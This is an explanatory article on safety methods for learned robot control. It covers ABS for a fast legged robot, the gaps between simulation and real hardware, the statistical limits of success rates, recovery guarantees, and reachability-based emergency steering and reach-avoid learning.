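The calculation assumes that the robot reaches the new velocity instantly. If slowing from 3 m/s to 1 m/s took 0.3 seconds, the robot would cover about 60 cm in that time, which the constraint doesn't account for. Repeating the calculation as the robot slows down corrects the command but can't undo the distance already covered.

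ABS switches to the recovery policy when it estimates that the fast policy is unsafe. Unlike a rollout-based filter, it doesn't check whether the recovery policy can still avoid the obstacle.

### Fewer collisions, more timeouts

He and colleagues tested the system in simulation on courses with eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 m rectangle, much denser than most of the training courses. The table gives averages over three training runs, each tested on 10,000 episodes. The speeds are averages over successful episodes only.

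| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Fast policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| ABS without relabelled collisions | 81.7% | 14.7% | 3.6% | 2.27 m/s |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| PPO-Lagrangian with recovery | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

Adding the value and the recovery policy cut collisions by 16 percentage points, but timeouts rose by 14 points and the success rate hardly changed. In effect, most of the runs that would have crashed now ended with the robot stuck. He et al. explain that dense obstacles can form a dead end that the robot has not learned to leave. Both outcomes fail the requirement to reach the goal without a collision, though a stuck robot does far less damage.

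Halving the reward for speed did not make the fast policy as safe as ABS, which can switch to a recovery policy. In tests by He and colleagues, the fast policy alone still collided in 15.5% of episodes with the halved reward. ABS collided in 4.4% with twice the normal reward for speed, and it ran slightly faster on average, at 2.15 m/s.

### What changes on the real robot

He and colleagues ran ABS ten times at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. It reached the goal in at least nine of the ten runs at each site. In example runs it averaged 1.5 m/s in a corridor, 2.1 m/s in a hall and 2.3 m/s outdoors. The fast policy alone was quicker than ABS but collided more often, while PPO-Lagrangian was both slower and less safe than ABS. Success rates were higher than in simulation, presumably because the real sites were less crowded.

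**Detection.** In simulation, the policies receive exact ray distances. On the robot, another network estimates them from a depth camera. In the dim corridor, this network failed to detect some objects, which caused ABS's only collision there. The value network cannot correct such an error because it uses the same estimates. The robot also has no view to the side or behind.

Late detection leaves the robot less room to react. At 3 m/s, it travels 30 cm during a delay of 0.1 seconds. In *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how warning time affects the ability of a robot with wheels on its legs to dodge fast objects. Like ABS, their system has two specialised low-level policies, one for careful movement and one for violent manoeuvres, but a third policy chooses between them. In simulation, the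 robot dodged 29% of objects with less than a second's warning, 93% with one to two seconds and 97% with two to three. Some of the shortest warnings presumably left no time for any policy to succeed.

A sensor model can be made safer by training it to underestimate distances rather than overestimate them. *REASAN* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to estimate distances from laser scanner (LiDAR) data, and penalises overestimates about twice as heavily as underestimates. In a simulated test where a robot had to hold its position while obstacles crossed it, the success rate was 66% with this penalty and 28% with equal penalties for both errors.

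ABS learned its values among stationary obstacles. A robot running at 3 m/s reaches a stationary person 3 m away in 1 second, but if the person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, they meet in 0.67 seconds. He et al. showed the robot dodging people, a stroller and moving bins, but they warn that it may collide with anything that moves faster than the recovery policy can.

Yuan and colleagues train with moving obstacles. They use a shield policy that converts every velocity command into a safer one, instead of switching to a recovery policy. The shield policy uses 180 rays that cover the full circle around the robot. Their Unitree Go2 ran for nearly 14 minutes across four tests without a collision, at speeds of up to 2 m/s. A person blocked its way in some of the tests.

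However, the robot could not detect a 30 cm high obstacle below the LiDAR's view, and it fell over when a small box on a rod came over it quickly from behind. In the densest simulated course with moving obstacles, about 20% of runs failed before time ran out, so the clean record on the real robot partly reflects easier conditions.

**The simulator's physics.** The fast policy of ABS peaked at 4.0 m/s in simulation but 3.1 m/s on the robot. A policy trained the more usual way, to follow velocity commands, reached 4.1 m/s in simulation but only 2.5 m/s on the robot, so simulated speed did not predict which policy would run faster on the robot. To prepare the fast policy for differences between the simulator and the real world, He and colleagues added random forces at the joints and false obstacle readings during training. Without the random forces, the real robot's head hit the ground while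 it was running. Without the false readings, the robot sometimes trembled near walls, which had not been included in the simulation.

Better sensing doesn't remove these problems. In Zhao and colleagues' hardware tests, a motion-capture system tracked the robot and the boxes, sticks and feet it had to dodge. The robot succeeded in 71% of 75 trials. It failed mainly because its motors reached their limits, measurements were delayed, or friction and motor response differed from the simulator.

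Real data can narrow the gap. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained a filter that uses camera images and LiDAR to correct a humanoid robot's walking commands. Li then fine-tuned the filter on recordings from a physical Unitree G1 before using it on the robot. The filters that combined both sensors had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions.

### Why the result is statistical

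After ten successes in ten runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The simulated tests are far larger, but they measure an average over random courses, and ABS still collided in more than 5% of episodes.

More trials would give a better estimate of the failure rate, but they wouldn't guarantee safety, because the value network doesn't guarantee it. The network's inputs leave out the joints and everything outside the rays, so the same inputs can precede both a success and a crash. Training with a squared error pushes the network's estimate towards the average of these outcomes, so a state with a serious risk of a crash can still pass the threshold as safe. For example, if arrival has a value of −0.9 and a crash has a value of +1, a 40% risk of a crash gives an estimate of −0.14.

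The recovery calculation adds another source of error because it evaluates the network at velocities that the fast policy may never have had at that distance from an obstacle, where there is little training data. Fontanari and colleagues had a similar problem when they used their probability estimate to switch a simulated hopping robot to a backup policy. Switching raised the success rate by 6.4% on average, but the rate stayed below the intended 99%. They attribute the gap to a mismatch between the states in the training data and those that the other policy visited.

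A guarantee would have to cover the recovery itself. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, prove one for a trusted recovery controller and place no such demand on the controller that normally drives. Before deployment, they compute a tube of states around a reference trajectory. If the switch happens at time $\tau$ inside the tube, then

$$d(t)\le e^{-\gamma(t-\tau)}\,d(\tau),$$

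where $d$ is a weighted distance to the reference and $\gamma$ here is a rate of convergence. With a rate of 1 per second, the distance falls to at most 14% of its initial value after two seconds. The recovery also stays within the safe set and the limits of the actuators.

They tested this on a full-size autonomous racecar in the rain, where it repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive racing line at the limits of its grip. The proof assumes a reliable model of the car under the recovery controller, though it allows for some disturbance and model error. It also assumes the safe set is known, so the guarantee would not protect a robot from an obstacle its camera had missed.

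### Emergency steering on a slippery road

A reachability value can also guide training instead of triggering a switch. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, use one to teach a car to steer around a sudden obstacle. On a road with a friction coefficient of about 0.3, a car at 15 m/s needs about 38 m to stop. Their simulated obstacle is centred 40 m down the road, so braking alone would stop the car barely in time, if at all. Sharp steering can avoid the obstacle but may make the car spin.

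Their safety margin therefore combines the overlap between car and obstacle with a measure of the car's stability, and is positive if either is unsafe. To learn how this margin develops over time, they recorded more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres by five professional drivers in a production car. Mirroring and shifting the recordings gave them about 4.4 million transitions. They trained a network on these transitions to predict the worst future margin that a good driver could achieve from each state.

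The estimate $V$ then becomes a cost for each step:

$$c=\min\Big\{1,\;\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{V}{\epsilon}\Big\}\Big\},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how quickly the cost rises. The cost is zero while the car can still stay safe and grows once it can't, which may be well before contact. A version of SAC with Stooke and colleagues' Lagrangian method learns to steer under a limit on the total cost, while a separate controller regulates the speed.

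In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared this policy with one whose cost used only the current margin. Neither policy hit the obstacle over ten random seeds. The policy with the reachability cost always returned to its lane and reached the target beyond the obstacle, while the other did so in 70% of runs. If each seed was one run, the difference between ten successes and seven could easily be due to chance.

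In a real test at about 15 m/s, with the car's electronic stability control switched off, they compared the policy with a controller that plans a path and tracks it.

| Largest value during the manoeuvre | Learned policy | Planning controller |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Turning rate | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Steering angle | 4.96° | 11.25° |

Jiang and colleagues report a single comparison with one stationary obstacle. Both controllers avoided it, so the test shows smoother handling but not fewer collisions. The theory behind the value allows for the worst disturbance, but the training target uses only the next state in each recording. The network therefore learned only about the disturbances the drivers encountered.

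A reachability value had a similar effect on a real Franka robot arm in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026). With a filter based on this value, the arm began to correct its path 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before its closest approach to an obstacle. With a barrier based on distance alone, it began only about 0.1 seconds before and moved less smoothly. There were no collisions with either method.

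### Obstacles announced late or never seen

Sometimes the user decides which regions to avoid only after training. *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) handles this case with RADT, a method that uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The transformer takes as input a list of regions to avoid and a goal, followed by the states and actions so far, and predicts the next action. The list can have any length, so the user can add regions without retraining the policy.

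The training data are random movements without rewards or costs. For each recorded trajectory, the method treats the final state as the intended goal and makes two copies. The copy labeled "success" lists regions that the trajectory happened to miss, and the copy labeled "failure" lists regions that it crossed. At run time, the input always contains the success label.

Li and Zitnik tested RADT on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal while avoiding a box-shaped region. With the widest boxes used in training, RADT reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and spent 4.9% of its steps inside the region. The competing method that best avoided the region spent 1.1% of its steps there. With boxes 1.5 times as wide, RADT spent 41% of its steps inside without being retrained, while the competing method spent 46% after the researchers retrained it for that size.

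These regions are preferences, and the arm can pass through them. Li and Zitnik suggest uses such as keeping a vehicle out of construction zones when possible. If the region were a solid obstacle, even the 4.9% would be far too much. All their results come from simulations, including mazes and a model of gene activity in cells.

A policy can also be unable to observe an obstacle's size at any point, as with Zivi Hao's robot arm and its two unobserved pillars. The pillars always stand in nearly the same place, so the policy learns their positions from the penalties during training and follows the same path to a given goal regardless of their radius. Each extra millimetre of radius therefore reduces the clearance by a millimetre. With the potential-field penalty, the average clearance is still 22.9 mm at the largest radius tested.

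Without that penalty, the success rate drops to 69.3% when the pillar's radius is 5 mm larger than in training, even though the average path still clears the pillar. The wider margin protects against thicker pillars and small movements, and Zivi Hao tested drifts of up to 15 mm. If someone moved a pillar to a different part of the workspace, the policy could not detect the change.
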